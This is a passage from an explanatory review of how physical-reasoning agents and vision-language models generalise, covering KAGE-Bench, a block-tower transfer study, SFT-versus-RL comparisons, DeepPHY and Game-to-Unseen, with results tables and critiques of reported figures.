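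Robot 2 copes with heavier blocks but fails when familiar parts appear in a new combination. It may have learned separate routines for ramps and cylinders, with no way to combine them. Training it on more masses would waste time. Its failure is also more informative about whether an agent has learned a physical rule, because the robot had already seen both the ramp and the cylinder.

Before accepting either diagnosis, the researcher should check that a robot can pass the test at all. If a third robot trains on heavy blocks and also scores 20 per cent, the blocks may be too heavy for the fingers. The same check works for cylinders on ramps. The researcher could also raise the mass a few grams at a time. A sudden drop in success just above 100 grams would suggest that Robot 1's behaviour depends on the training range, while a slow decline would fit a policy that works in general but lacks force.

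I-PHYRE contains a weaker but real example of similar totals with different results by split. A2C solved ten of the 30 test games when planning in advance and 11 when planning on the fly. The agent that planned in advance solved five noisy, two compositional and three multi-ball games, while the one that planned on the fly solved three, three and five. The totals don't show these differences, though with so few games they may be due to chance.

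### KAGE-Bench: the same method for appearances

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent use of this method, and it varies what the agent sees. The agents play a simple platform game in which a character runs to the right and jumps over gaps and obstacles. Each test changes one visual setting and keeps the obstacles, physics and rewards the same. There are 34 pairs of training and test settings in six groups. Cherepanov and colleagues trained ten agents for each pair, using PPO with an image network.

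Because the game itself is the same, any drop must come from how the agent responds to the changed picture. Cherepanov and colleagues prove this for agents without memory. Let s be the true state of the game, o the image on the screen, and O_ξ(o|s) the probability of that image under visual settings ξ. The agent's behaviour in state s is then

π_ξ(a|s) = Σ_o π(a|o) O_ξ(o|s).

(The original uses an integral instead of the sum.) Changing the picture is equivalent to replacing one policy with another in the same game. A gap therefore can't come from physically harder test levels, which were a constant worry with PHYRE and Phy-Q.

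These are the average success rates, in per cent:

| What changed | Pairs | Training setting | Test setting | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 9 | 83 | 11 | 72 |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 82 | 16 | 66 |
| Colour of the layout | 1 | 86 | 32 | 54 |
| Background | 10 | 90 | 42 | 48 |
| Distracting objects | 6 | 81 | 56 | 25 |
| Character's appearance | 5 | 76 | 60 | 16 |

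Cherepanov and colleagues report the drops relative to the training score, which gives larger figures, from 21 per cent for the character's appearance to 87 per cent for filters. For both the training and test settings, they recorded the best score each agent reached at any point in training. The test scores are therefore optimistic, because a developer who couldn't see the test results would not know when to stop training.

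As a control, a policy that always runs right and jumps, without using the image, succeeds 59 per cent of the time. After a large shift in hue, the trained agents succeeded 1 per cent of the time, so they would have done much better by ignoring the image and following this policy. The control loses a great deal of reward by jumping constantly. Even so, a success rate of 60 per cent after a change in the character's appearance is less impressive than it looks, because the control does almost as well.

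Measuring only the distance the agents ran would have hidden most of the problem. With filters, the average distance fell by 12 per cent. The agents still ran and jumped, but they rarely got far enough to count as finishing before time ran out.

Even a score for one named property can average very different results. Across the ten background pairs, agents lost an average of 53 per cent of their success rate, but the loss was more than 90 per cent in five pairs and less than 20 per cent in the other five. The size of the loss depended on what the agents had trained on. In one set of tests with a skeleton as the character, agents that had seen only a black background fell from 95 per cent to 1 per cent on a purple one. Agents that had trained with three background pictures scored 97 per cent in training and 98 per cent with a new picture.

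This fits the result with random goals in CausalWorld, where varying a property during training also helped agents handle changes in that property. But not every kind of variety helps in this way. Cherepanov and colleagues trained another set of agents on images partly covered by random patches of colour. These agents did better on seven of the eight hardest pairs, but after the hue shift they still succeeded only 3 per cent of the time.

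The ranking of the six groups is specific to this game and this type of agent. Cherepanov and colleagues chose the 34 pairs after a trial with the same kind of PPO agent, and they warn against treating the order as universal. The results also provide little evidence about whether an agent has learned physical rules, because it may judge jumps well and still fail when it can't recognise a ledge in a new colour.

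### Properties nobody thought to vary

A profile covers only the properties that its benchmark varies. I-PHYRE keeps friction constant, so an agent that had memorised how fast things slide at that one friction could solve all 40 games. KAGE-Bench leaves out changes of perspective. CausalWorld varies more properties, but it can't vary all of them. If every block in training and testing had its weight spread evenly, a robot that always grips objects in the middle could pass every test and still drop a hammer, because most of a hammer's weight is at one end.

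The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin are a real example. New backgrounds and obstacles would not have exposed their mistake, because running to the end would still have earned the reward. Langosco and colleagues found the mistake because they thought to move the coin.

Testing one property at a time can also miss failures that occur only when two properties change together. A robot might manage heavy blocks and distant goals separately, but run out of time when it has to move a heavy block a long way. With ten properties and two ranges for each, there are ten single changes, 45 pairs and 1,024 total combinations. CausalWorld's protocols sample a few of these combinations, including the one in which every property changes.

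That last protocol, P11, can reveal weaknesses that the single-property tests miss. An agent that does well when each property changes alone but badly on P11 must have trouble with some combination of changes. The researcher can't tell from the score which combination it is, but does learn that the profile is incomplete. Even P11 doesn't vary properties that are missing from CausalWorld, so finding weaknesses related to them requires tasks from another source.

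## Block towers: training on one physical question and testing on another

A benchmark can also keep the objects the same and change the question. In *Can vision language models learn intuitive physics from interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to answer one question about a tower of toy blocks, such as how far to move a misplaced block, and tested it on others, such as whether the tower will fall. The model answered its training question almost perfectly on new images but did badly on most of the other questions. Learning by trial and error gave it no consistent advantage over training on correct answers.

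### Two sets of images and four questions

The images come from ThreeDWorld, a 3D simulator, and show two to four coloured cubes. In the top-block images, the cubes form a neat stack except for the top one, which sits too far to the left or right. In the side-block images, one cube lies on the floor beside the tower. The camera angle and the size of the cubes never change, so a distance in pixels always corresponds to the same real distance.

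Schulze Buschoff and colleagues use the word "task" for each of four kinds of problem, which we can call questions:

| Question | Images | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Top block | Yes or no: is the tower stable? |
| Top shift | Top block | One number: how far to move the block left or right |
| Side shift | Side block | One number: how far to move the block left or right |
| Side placement | Side block | Two numbers: how far to move the block sideways and up |

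On the stability question, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and an illegal one (an answer that the scoring program can't read) −1. On the other three, the reward depends on the distance d between the block's final position and the best position. An answer that produces a stable tower earns

20 × e^(−d²),

and one that doesn't usually earns

2 × e^(−d²) − 2.

A perfect answer earns 20, a near miss slightly less, and a bad miss about −2. Illegal answers earn −5. Side placement has extra penalties for putting the block inside the tower or under the floor.

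An average near 0 on this scale is poor. A model that placed the block perfectly once in 11 attempts and missed badly in the other 10 would average 0.

### Learning from groups of answers

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. They used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models that solve maths problems. GRPO is a variant of PPO, which trains a second network, typically about as large as the model being trained, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without this network by comparing several answers to the same question.

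For each image, the model first generates a group of answers, 16 in this study. They differ because the model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to its predicted probabilities. The reward function then scores every answer. Next, GRPO calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_16)) / std(r_1, …, r_16).

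If four answers receive a reward of 18 and twelve receive −2, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 8.7, so the four good answers have an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all 16 answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that image.

Finally, GRPO adjusts the model so that the tokens in good answers become more likely and those in bad answers less likely. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model generated the answer. For each token, GRPO tries to increase

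min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − η, 1 + η) × A),

where the clip function keeps ρ within a small distance η of 1. Once a good token's probability has risen by the fraction η, there is nothing more to gain by raising it further in that round, which prevents large jumps. The original method also penalises the model for drifting away from a reference version of itself. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues left this penalty out, as many recent studies do.

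For comparison, they trained other copies of the model by supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model an image with the best answer and raises the probability of each token in that answer. Both methods ran for 10,000 steps and updated adapters of the same size. (An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed.)

The researchers expected GRPO to generalise better because children seem to learn about objects by playing with them. But GRPO training was a very limited form of play. The model saw one image, gave one answer and received a numerical reward, without seeing the block move.

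### The transfer matrix

A transfer matrix shows how a model trained on each question scores on every question. These are the average scores after training with GRPO:

| Trained on | Stability (max. 1) | Top shift (max. 20) | Side shift (max. 20) | Side placement (max. 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | **0.943** | 10.6 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Top shift | 0.788 | **20.0** | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Side shift | 0.503 | 0.0 | **20.0** | 3.7 |
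| Side placement | −0.264 | 0.8 | 5.4 | **19.9** |

The bold scores on the diagonal measure local generalisation, which is performance on new images with the same question. All four are close to the maximum. The other twelve scores measure transfer to a different question, and most are close to or below zero.

Scores are best compared within a column, because every model in a column was tested on the same question with the same images. In the top-shift column, for example, the model trained on side shift scores 20 points lower than the one trained on top shift, so the question itself can't be too hard.

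Transfer is limited and occurs mostly between questions that use the same set of images. The stability and top-shift models do fairly well on each other's question, and the two side-block models do so to a lesser extent. Almost nothing transfers in either direction between top shift and side shift, although the answer to both is a single number that centres the block.

This failure is striking because one rule solves both tasks: measure the block's distance from the centre and move it back by that amount. The side block starts further away, so training on either task gives the model no practice with the distances in the other. Kirk and colleagues would call this extrapolation. The failure shows that the model didn't learn the rule for all distances, though it may have learned a version that works only for those in its training images.

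### When two questions depend on the same distance

Stability and top shift make a better test because they use the same images, and the answers to both depend on the top block's offset. Let x be the offset from the centre of the tower and w the width of a block. Since the blocks below are perfectly stacked, the tower is stable when the middle of the top block is still above the block beneath it:

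|x| < w/2.

The best shift is −x, converted to the units of the answer. A model that can work out the shift needs only the threshold to judge stability.

The GRPO model trained on top shift scored either 0.624 or 0.788 on stability, depending on where one looks in the study. The running text gives 0.624 for both GRPO and supervised fine-tuning. The full matrix and a separate table of legal answers both give 0.788 for GRPO, and the latter gives 0.624 for supervised fine-tuning. The lower figure in the text is therefore probably the supervised result, repeated by mistake. (Two diagonal figures also differ: the text has 0.969 for stability and 17.3 for side placement, where the matrix has 0.943 and 19.9.)

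The correction matters because Schulze Buschoff and colleagues describe transfer between these questions as very limited and find no benefit from interaction. The GRPO model scores 0.788, which is 16 points above the supervised model and more than halfway from chance to the score of the model trained on stability. But the untrained model was already above chance on stability, and its score rose only slightly during training on top shift.

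Models trained on stability and tested on top shift scored 10.6 with GRPO and 12.2 with supervised fine-tuning. These are among the highest scores on a question the model wasn't trained on. They are surprising because judging stability doesn't require knowing which way the block has moved, though a model can also earn points on top shift without knowing this. If the tower is already stable, leaving the block almost where it is earns a positive reward because the tower stays standing. Comparing the direction of each answer with that of the offset would show how much of the score came from such small moves.

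### Wrong answers and illegal answers

The model trained on side placement should find side shift easy, because it only has to leave out the second number. With GRPO it scored 5.4 out of 20, mainly because it often gave two numbers anyway. Counting only its legal answers, it scored 12.8. If p is the share of illegal answers, then

12.8 × (1 − p) − 5 × p = 5.4,

so p is about 42 per cent.

About half of the shortfall from 20 therefore comes from the format, and the other half comes from legal answers that put the block in the wrong place. The supervised model had neither problem and scored 19.3, so the skill can transfer. GRPO seems to have tied the skill more closely to the two-number format.

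The same model scored −0.264 on stability, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, because 5,770 of its 10,000 answers were illegal. Of the remaining answers, 74 per cent were correct. That accuracy may not extend to all the towers, since the model may have answered in the right format mainly on certain kinds of image, and those may have been easier.

Both scores are useful because the raw score measures whether the model does what the prompt asks, while the legal-only score comes closer to measuring what it can work out. For side shift, researchers could get a cleaner measure by reading only the first of the two numbers, so that every image counts.

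Answer format can't explain the failures to generalise between top shift and side shift, because both tasks require one number from −600 to 600. The wording of the prompt doesn't seem to be the main problem either, because the trained models' scores changed little when Schulze Buschoff and colleagues rephrased the training questions in four ways.

### The same question about other images

The researchers also tested the models on the stability question using 100 photographs of real wooden towers. The models trained on simulated stability images judged 60 per cent correctly with GRPO and 59 per cent with supervised fine-tuning, both below the human average. With so few photographs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so these scores are barely distinguishable from guessing. The models trained on the other questions did no better, and the lowest score, 31 per cent, came from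 the GRPO model that often gave illegal answers to the stability question.

The same group had found similar results in *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition* (2025), which used only supervised training. A model trained on simulated towers of two to four blocks transferred to somewhat taller simulated towers, but in the photographs it beat chance only on towers of four blocks.

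Han, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *From Diagnosis to Improvement*, found that transfer can weaken gradually as scenes become less familiar. They trained an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to judge whether stacks of objects would stay up, first with supervised examples of reasoning and then with GRPO. Its accuracy on new stacks from the same source rose from 52 to 77 per cent, about the level of human experts. Accuracy rose from 51 to 66 per cent on two-dimensional towers, but stayed at about 50 per cent on scenes in which outside forces act on the objects. They updated all the model's weights during reinforcement learning, so small adapters can't be the only reason for poor transfer.

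### What the model represents and how fast it relearns

A model may contain the information it needs and still fail to use it. To test for this, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues used linear probes, simple statistical models trained to predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. Using 600 top-block images, they trained one set of probes to predict whether the tower was stable and another to predict the top block's offset.

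The probes' predictions for both questions were already very accurate with the untrained model, and neither kind of training changed their accuracy much. The model itself judged stability far less accurately than the probes did. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues conclude that the model has the competence to answer both questions but doesn't use it to perform well.

The researchers point out that a few pixels along the middle of the image are enough to determine whether the tower is stable. A probe might therefore succeed because the network passes on those pixels, even if nothing in the network treats the offset as a distance. Training the same probes on the raw images would show how much the network adds.

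Relearning speed is a more practical measure of transfer. If training on top shift gives a model something useful for judging stability, it should need fewer examples to learn the stability question. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had shown no direct transfer between the two. They took copies from different points in its top-shift training and gave each one 100 steps of supervised training on stability. The copies then reached these accuracies, in per cent:

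| Earlier steps on top shift | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.8 | 84.4 | 82.9 | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| GRPO | 74.9 | 69.5 | 74.5 | 65.9 | 58.8 |

A copy without any top-shift training did worse at first, partly because it hadn't learned to format its answers. After the same 100 steps, all its answers were legal but it still did worse, so the top-shift training had taught the others something besides the format.

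This is the study's best evidence that a model learned something reusable that didn't show in its scores on the new question. It doesn't show what the model learned, which could be a better estimate of the offset or just a habit of looking at the top block. The fall in the GRPO row suggests that longer training made the model more specialised. The comparison between the rows is less certain because the extra training was supervised, which may have favoured models already trained that way.

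### Attempts to improve transfer

More training did not improve transfer. When Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO for up to 48,000 steps, the model lost even the transfer from side placement to side shift that it had shown earlier. Using smaller adapters, allowing more room for written reasoning or freezing the image encoder did not help either.

They then trained the same GRPO model on two questions in turn, side shift followed by stability. Top shift combines the kind of answer from side shift with the images from stability, so it mostly tests recombination, although the distances are shorter than in side shift. The model failed top shift, so it hadn't learned to combine the two skills, but it could still answer both training questions, apart from some trouble with the format of the first. A supervised model trained in the same order quickly got worse at the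 first question, while one trained on both at once did reasonably well on both.

A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL showed no meaningful transfer from top shift to other questions when trained with GRPO, but some transfer to stability when trained on correct answers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO had produced better transfer than training on correct answers. Only one result is reported for each combination, so the differences may partly reflect chance in training.

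The multi-step version addressed the objection that the model never sees what an action does. The model saw a side-block image, an action, the resulting image, a second action and its result, and then had to give the final move. After 10,000 steps of GRPO it did this well, but it couldn't answer the single-image version, and a model trained on the single-image version couldn't answer the multi-step one. The model still didn't choose the first two actions, so it couldn't test its own ideas and learn from the results.

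Schulze Buschoff and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They trained their models on one or two questions, whereas robot policies have gained from training on many tasks. They used compressed models with small adapters, and the models nearly always acted only once. The results are good evidence that narrow training of this kind produces narrow behaviour, but much weaker evidence about what a model could learn from long experience with many kinds of objects.

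### Why an earlier study favoured reinforcement learning

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, had reached a different conclusion about the two training methods. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game and on street navigation. In the card game, the model must use arithmetic to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The navigation task used compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Other tests changed the colour of the cards or moved to new cities.

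These are the scores on the changed versions, in per cent:

| Change | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text only | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card values, with images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Direction words, text only | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Direction words, with images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Card colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| New cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

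The direction-word rows measure correct steps, not completed routes. Reinforcement learning helped in every case, though only slightly in the card game with new values. Supervised fine-tuning always made the model worse.

The two studies tested different kinds of transfer. In the first four rows, the prompt states exactly what has changed, and the rest of the game stays the same. In the tower study, the model has to use the offset for a different purpose. Chu and colleagues also started reinforcement learning from a model with some supervised training, and let it revise its answers after feedback from a checking program. With ten rounds of checking, the score on new card values rose by 6 points, but with one round it rose by only 0.5. The tower models got a single attempt, so their training was closer to the one-round version.

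Some of the supervised models' failures also came from not following the new instructions. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) showed this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A supervised model solved 98 per cent of puzzles with the usual commands and none when the prompt renamed the commands. When the researchers showed it the renamed commands but scored its answers by the old ones, it solved 93 per cent, so it could still solve the puzzles but kept using the old commands.

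When Lin and colleagues varied the names during training, the model solved 84 to 92 per cent of puzzles with unfamiliar names. This did not help with harder puzzles that had two boxes instead of one, of which the model solved 33 per cent, compared with 35 per cent before. Adding worked reasoning to the varied prompts raised that to 58 per cent, while the reinforcement-learning model solved 36 per cent. The reasoning came from another model trained by reinforcement learning, so supervised training benefited indirectly from reinforcement learning.

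The amount of training data can also affect which method generalises better. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), Hou, Zhang and colleagues trained language models on maths and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning did better when supervised training used one correct answer per problem. That advantage disappeared when supervised training used as many sampled answers as reinforcement learning did, and supervised training did better when it used a suitable mixture of answers from two models. Matching the data this way would probably change little in the tower study, because each shift question has a single best number and more correct answers would only repeat it.

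## Holding out whole games: DeepPHY and Game-to-Unseen

The block-tower study changed the question but kept the objects the same. Researchers can also change nearly everything at once by training a model on some games and testing it on others. DeepPHY makes this possible for vision-language models by giving six physics games a common interface, and Game-to-Unseen extends the idea to more than 1,000 video games. Models trained on some of the games did better on others, sometimes well above chance. What carried over is less clear, because a model can also improve by learning to answer in the right format or to stop repeating failed moves.

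### Six games, one interface

PHYRE and I-PHYRE are two of the six games in *DeepPHY*:

| Game | Goal | What the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| PHYRE | Make the green ball touch a target | A grid cell and a size for one added ball |
| I-PHYRE | Drop every red ball into the hole | Which blocks to remove, and when |
| Kinetix | Make a green shape touch a blue one and avoid red | A setting for each motor and thruster |
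| Pooltool | Pot the 9-ball | The speed of the shot and where to hit the cue ball |
| Angry Birds | Destroy all the pigs | Launch angle and power |
| Cut the Rope | Deliver a piece of candy to a small monster | Which ropes to cut or objects to tap, and when |

DeepPHY uses the original commercial Angry Birds, not the research version in Phy-Q. It simplifies the controls because vision-language models are unreliable at giving exact coordinates. In Pooltool, a billiards simulator, the program automatically aims at the lowest-numbered ball on the table. The model chooses one of three speeds and one of nine points on the cue ball, so it has only 27 possible shots.

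DeepPHY tested 17 models without training them on the games. The best on PHYRE, OpenAI's o3, solved 23 per cent of the puzzles within ten attempts, compared with 8 per cent for a random agent. On I-PHYRE, o3 solved 82 per cent and the random agent solved 63 per cent. Asking a model to predict the result of its action before acting usually lowered its score.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what frontier models can do at the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's results on Interphyre suggest that newer models can do much better, at least when they can run experiments first.

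### Learning from failed attempts

In *ICPRL*, Xu, Bu and colleagues (2026) used DeepPHY to test generalisation. They trained models on PHYRE and I-PHYRE, then tested them on the other four games without further training.

Their system has a policy, which proposes actions, and a predictor, both built on Qwen2.5-VL with 3 or 7 billion parameters. The policy's input includes the current image and a record of its failed attempts at the same puzzle, so it can change its approach without changing its weights. It was trained first on solutions from larger models, which usually took five to ten attempts, and then with GRPO.

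Standard GRPO gives a whole sequence of attempts one advantage. Xu and colleagues calculate a separate advantage for each turn k, based on the rewards from that turn onwards:

R_k = r_k + 0.95 r_(k+1) + 0.95² r_(k+2) + …

If each attempt counts as a turn, a success on the tenth attempt still adds 0.95⁹, or 0.63, to the return of the first attempt. An early failure can therefore earn credit if it leads to a later success. This encourages the policy to explore, but gives it only a mild incentive to succeed immediately.

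Training on failures had a similar effect even without GRPO. One 7-billion-parameter model was trained on I-PHYRE solutions that worked the first time. It solved 36 per cent of the test games on its first attempt and had solved no more after ten. Another was trained on the same number of examples, including failed attempts, and went from 12 per cent on its first attempt to 50 per cent after ten.

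### Choosing among predicted outcomes

The predictor estimates whether an action will succeed. To train it, Xu and colleagues found the successful actions for each puzzle and added an equal number of varied failures. They ran every action in the simulator and saved five images of each run. A larger model described the events, and people corrected the descriptions. The predictor learned to produce a description and a probability of success from the opening image and the action. Only the probability affects the choice of action.

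Suppose the policy proposes 32 shots in an Angry Birds level: 20 at 45 degrees, 8 at 30 degrees and 4 at 60 degrees, all at full power. Their shares of the proposals are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The predictor gives the 45-degree shot a 30 per cent chance of success, and slightly different shots an average of 28 per cent. The score combines the two, so that a shot gets less credit if a small error would ruin it:

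0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.28 = 0.295.

The 30-degree shot has a predicted chance of 60 per cent, and its neighbours average 40 per cent, so its score would be 0.55. But the system may never calculate that score, because it uses a search rule called PUCT to decide which proposal to examine next. Let P(a) be the share of proposals for action a, N(a) the number of times the search has examined it, N the total for all actions, and Q(a) the average score so far. The search picks the action with the highest value of

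Q(a) + 1.5 × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

If the search tries the 45-degree shot first, that shot's value becomes 0.295 + 0.469 = 0.764. The 30-degree shot has no score yet, so its value is 0.375. The search picks 45 degrees a second time, and then a third, when the values are 0.737 for 45 degrees and 0.530 for 30 degrees. The search ends after three identical choices in a row, so the system takes the 45-degree shot, which is the worse of the two.

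This happens only when the policy strongly favours one action, and the outcome depends on where the search begins. Still, it may help explain why the predictor changes the results so little.

### Results with and without the predictor

The table shows success rates in per cent for the 7-billion-parameter models that trained on both games:

| Test | Random agent | Untrained | Supervised | Supervised, with predictor | GRPO | GRPO, with predictor |
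|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training games* | | | | | | |
| PHYRE, 1 attempt | 1.5 | 0.7 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
| PHYRE, 10 attempts | 10.8 | 10.1 | 42.7 | 44.9 | 43.2 | 45.6 |
| I-PHYRE, 1 attempt | 23.3 | 32.4 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 13.3 | 13.1 |
| I-PHYRE, 10 attempts | 53.3 | 32.4 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| *Held-out games* | | | | | | |
| Kinetix | 21.4 | 13.5 | 15.1 | 14.9 | 19.2 | 19.0 |
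| Pooltool, 1 shot | 2.3 | 23.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pooltool, 15 shots | 48.0 | 26.5 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| Angry Birds | 17.6 | 20.6 | 41.2 | 44.1 | 45.6 | 47.1 |
| Cut the Rope | 11.4 | 9.1 | 16.6 | 19.3 | 17.1 | 21.2 |

The PHYRE and I-PHYRE scores come from test puzzles that the models did not train on.

The best evidence of transfer comes from Angry Birds. The full system passed 16 of 34 levels, compared with six for the random agent and seven for the untrained model. It also beat o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which passed 12 each, though DeepPHY's human player passed 22. On Cut the Rope, the full system scored almost twice as high as the random agent, but below Claude Opus 4, which scored 26 per cent. On Kinetix, it did no better than chance.

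Adding the predictor to the GRPO policy raised the Cut the Rope score by 4 points, or nearly four levels. On the other held-out games, it changed the score by 2 points or less. These differences don't support Xu and colleagues' description of the predictor's contribution as pivotal.

They also call GRPO clearly superior to supervised training. That is true on I-PHYRE, where it raised the ten-attempt score from 63 to 90 per cent. On the held-out games, GRPO's lead over supervised training was less than 5 points, with or without the predictor. As in the tower study, most of the benefit of reinforcement learning was limited to problems close to the training problem.

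### How repeated attempts raise a chance score

The formula for I-PHYRE's human players, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also gives a random agent's chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts if its chance on each is p. The results of *DeepPHY*'s random agent show how well this works in practice, in per cent:

| Game | Attempts | Success on the first | Predicted by the formula | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
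| PHYRE | 10 | 1.1 | 10.7 | 7.6 |
| I-PHYRE | 10 | 20.5 | 89.9 | 62.5 |
| Pooltool | 15 | 2.3 | 29.8 | 48.0 |

The formula overestimates success on PHYRE and I-PHYRE because some puzzles are much easier than others. If random play has a 40 per cent chance per attempt on half the puzzles and no chance on the rest, its average on the first attempt is 20 per cent. After ten attempts, it will have solved nearly all the easy puzzles and none of the hard ones, or about 50 per cent overall.

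The formula gives too low a figure for Pooltool because the 15 "attempts" are successive shots in one game. Pocketed balls stay off the table and the rest stay where they stopped, so each shot starts from a new position. After the opening shot, the random agent's chance per shot averages about 4.4 per cent, nearly twice its chance on the first. Those 14 later shots account for most of its 48 per cent.

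A random agent given the same number of attempts is therefore a better comparison than the formula, and much better than the random agent's first-attempt score. On Pooltool, the full system's 71 per cent is 69 points above the random agent's first-attempt score but only 23 points above the 48 per cent that the random agent reaches with the same number of attempts.

### What the Pooltool score can support

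Even a baseline of 48 per cent may be too easy to beat. The older model GPT-4o-mini always chose medium speed with top spin, and it potted the 9-ball on the eighth shot in every game. DeepPHY rightly dismisses this perfect score as the product of a fixed answer in an environment without randomness. But the 100 games must also have started from the same or very similar layouts, because otherwise the same shot would not have won on the eighth try every time.

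Repeating one shot, which doesn't require looking at the table, scores 29 points higher than the full system, so the Pooltool score is weak evidence of how a model would do on other tables.

The untrained model also repeated its shots, with less luck. It won 23.5 per cent of its games on the first shot and no more by the twelfth. If training had only made its choices as varied as the random agent's, its score would have risen from 26.5 to 48 per cent, which is almost half of the improvement to 71 per cent. The rest must come from better choices, but the model could simply have learned to prefer a few shots that happen to work from this layout.

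### Which training game helped?

Xu and colleagues also trained policies on one game at a time. These are the success rates of the GRPO policies without the predictor, after all the attempts allowed:

| Trained on | PHYRE | I-PHYRE | Kinetix | Pooltool | Angry Birds | Cut the Rope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10.1 | 32.4 | 13.5 | 26.5 | 20.6 | 9.1 |
| PHYRE | 40.0 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 66.0 | 41.2 | 16.1 |
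| I-PHYRE | 8.3 | 86.7 | 16.4 | 60.0 | 23.5 | 8.0 |
| Both | 43.2 | 90.0 | 19.2 | 69.0 | 45.6 | 17.1 |
| Random agent | 10.8 | 53.3 | 21.4 | 48.0 | 17.6 | 11.4 |

Training on either PHYRE or I-PHYRE did not help with the other. Both are two-dimensional games in which balls fall, roll and collide under gravity, so a model that had learned a general rule about rolling or falling from one game should have improved at the other in at least one of the two cases. The different answer formats may have hidden such a gain, because the model gives a cell and a size in PHYRE but a list of timed removals in I-PHYRE.

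Answer format could also explain why only PHYRE helped with Angry Birds, since both take two numbers that set up a single action. But PHYRE also raised the Cut the Rope score by 7 points, or about six levels, while I-PHYRE left it slightly lower. Answer format can't easily explain this, because the timed cuts in Cut the Rope are much closer to I-PHYRE's removals. Something other than the format may therefore have carried over from PHYRE, though the evidence is only a handful of levels.

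### Game-to-Unseen: a thousand games

Xu and colleagues trained on only two games, so they could not test whether more variety would help. For *IPR-1*, Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) assembled 863 games for old consoles, 134 browser games and three commercial games (*Portal 2*, *Astroneer* and *Minecraft*). They call the problem of playing a new game after training on others "Game-to-Unseen".

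One obstacle is that the same button may make a character jump in one game and tilt the camera in another. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a network to describe actions by their effects. The network summarises each change in a scene with one of 256 codes, then predicts the later image's features from the earlier image and the code. This training makes the network more likely to use similar codes for similar changes, such as moving right, even when the buttons differ.

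A second network predicts the outcome and reward of a sequence of codes. The policy, based on Qwen3-VL-8B, proposes eight sequences, and GRPO makes those with higher predicted rewards more likely. Unlike Xu and colleagues' policy, which was trained on real outcomes, this one is trained largely on predicted outcomes.

To test generalisation, Zhang and colleagues excluded 50 games from every stage of training (one passage gives the number as 20). They trained separate agents on sets of a few dozen to several hundred games, with a similar mix of physics, controls and genres in each set. The agents then played the held-out games without further training.

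### Survival, curiosity and utility

Games keep score in different ways, so Zhang and colleagues use three measures.

The survival score is the number of steps before the game ends, divided by a power of ten that depends on how long a random agent lasts. The divisor is 1,000 both for a game where the random agent lasts 150 steps and for one where it lasts 900, so the random agent scores 0.15 in the first game and 0.9 in the second. An average over games therefore depends on which games are included, unless researchers rescale the scores against the random agent, as Zhang and colleagues did in their main comparison.

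Curiosity uses an image network to measure how much the scenes an agent reaches differ from one another. An agent that wanders can therefore score higher on it than a person who heads straight for the goal.

Utility is closest to ordinary success. It compares the agent's result m, such as points or levels completed, with those of a random agent and a person:

Utility = (m − m_random) / (m_human − m_random).

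A score of 0 equals random play and 1 equals human play. The main comparison covers 200 games and rescales all three measures in this way:

| Agent | Survival | Curiosity | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained for utility | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| DQN, trained for utility | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5, prompted for utility | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
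| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained with Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.25 | 1.17 | 0.49 |

The new method had the best survival score of any agent, but PPO did better on utility. (A version of PPO trained for curiosity did better still, at 0.61.)

This comparison does not test the agents on unseen games. The PPO and DQN agents each use one network for all the games, and a second network sets that network's weights according to the game's identity. A new game has no learned identity, so these agents could not play it without a change to their design. The test with different numbers of training games covers only the new method, so it does not show whether ordinary reinforcement learning would transfer as well.

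### More training games, better scores

All three scores on the held-out games rose steadily as the number of training games increased, but the gains diminished.

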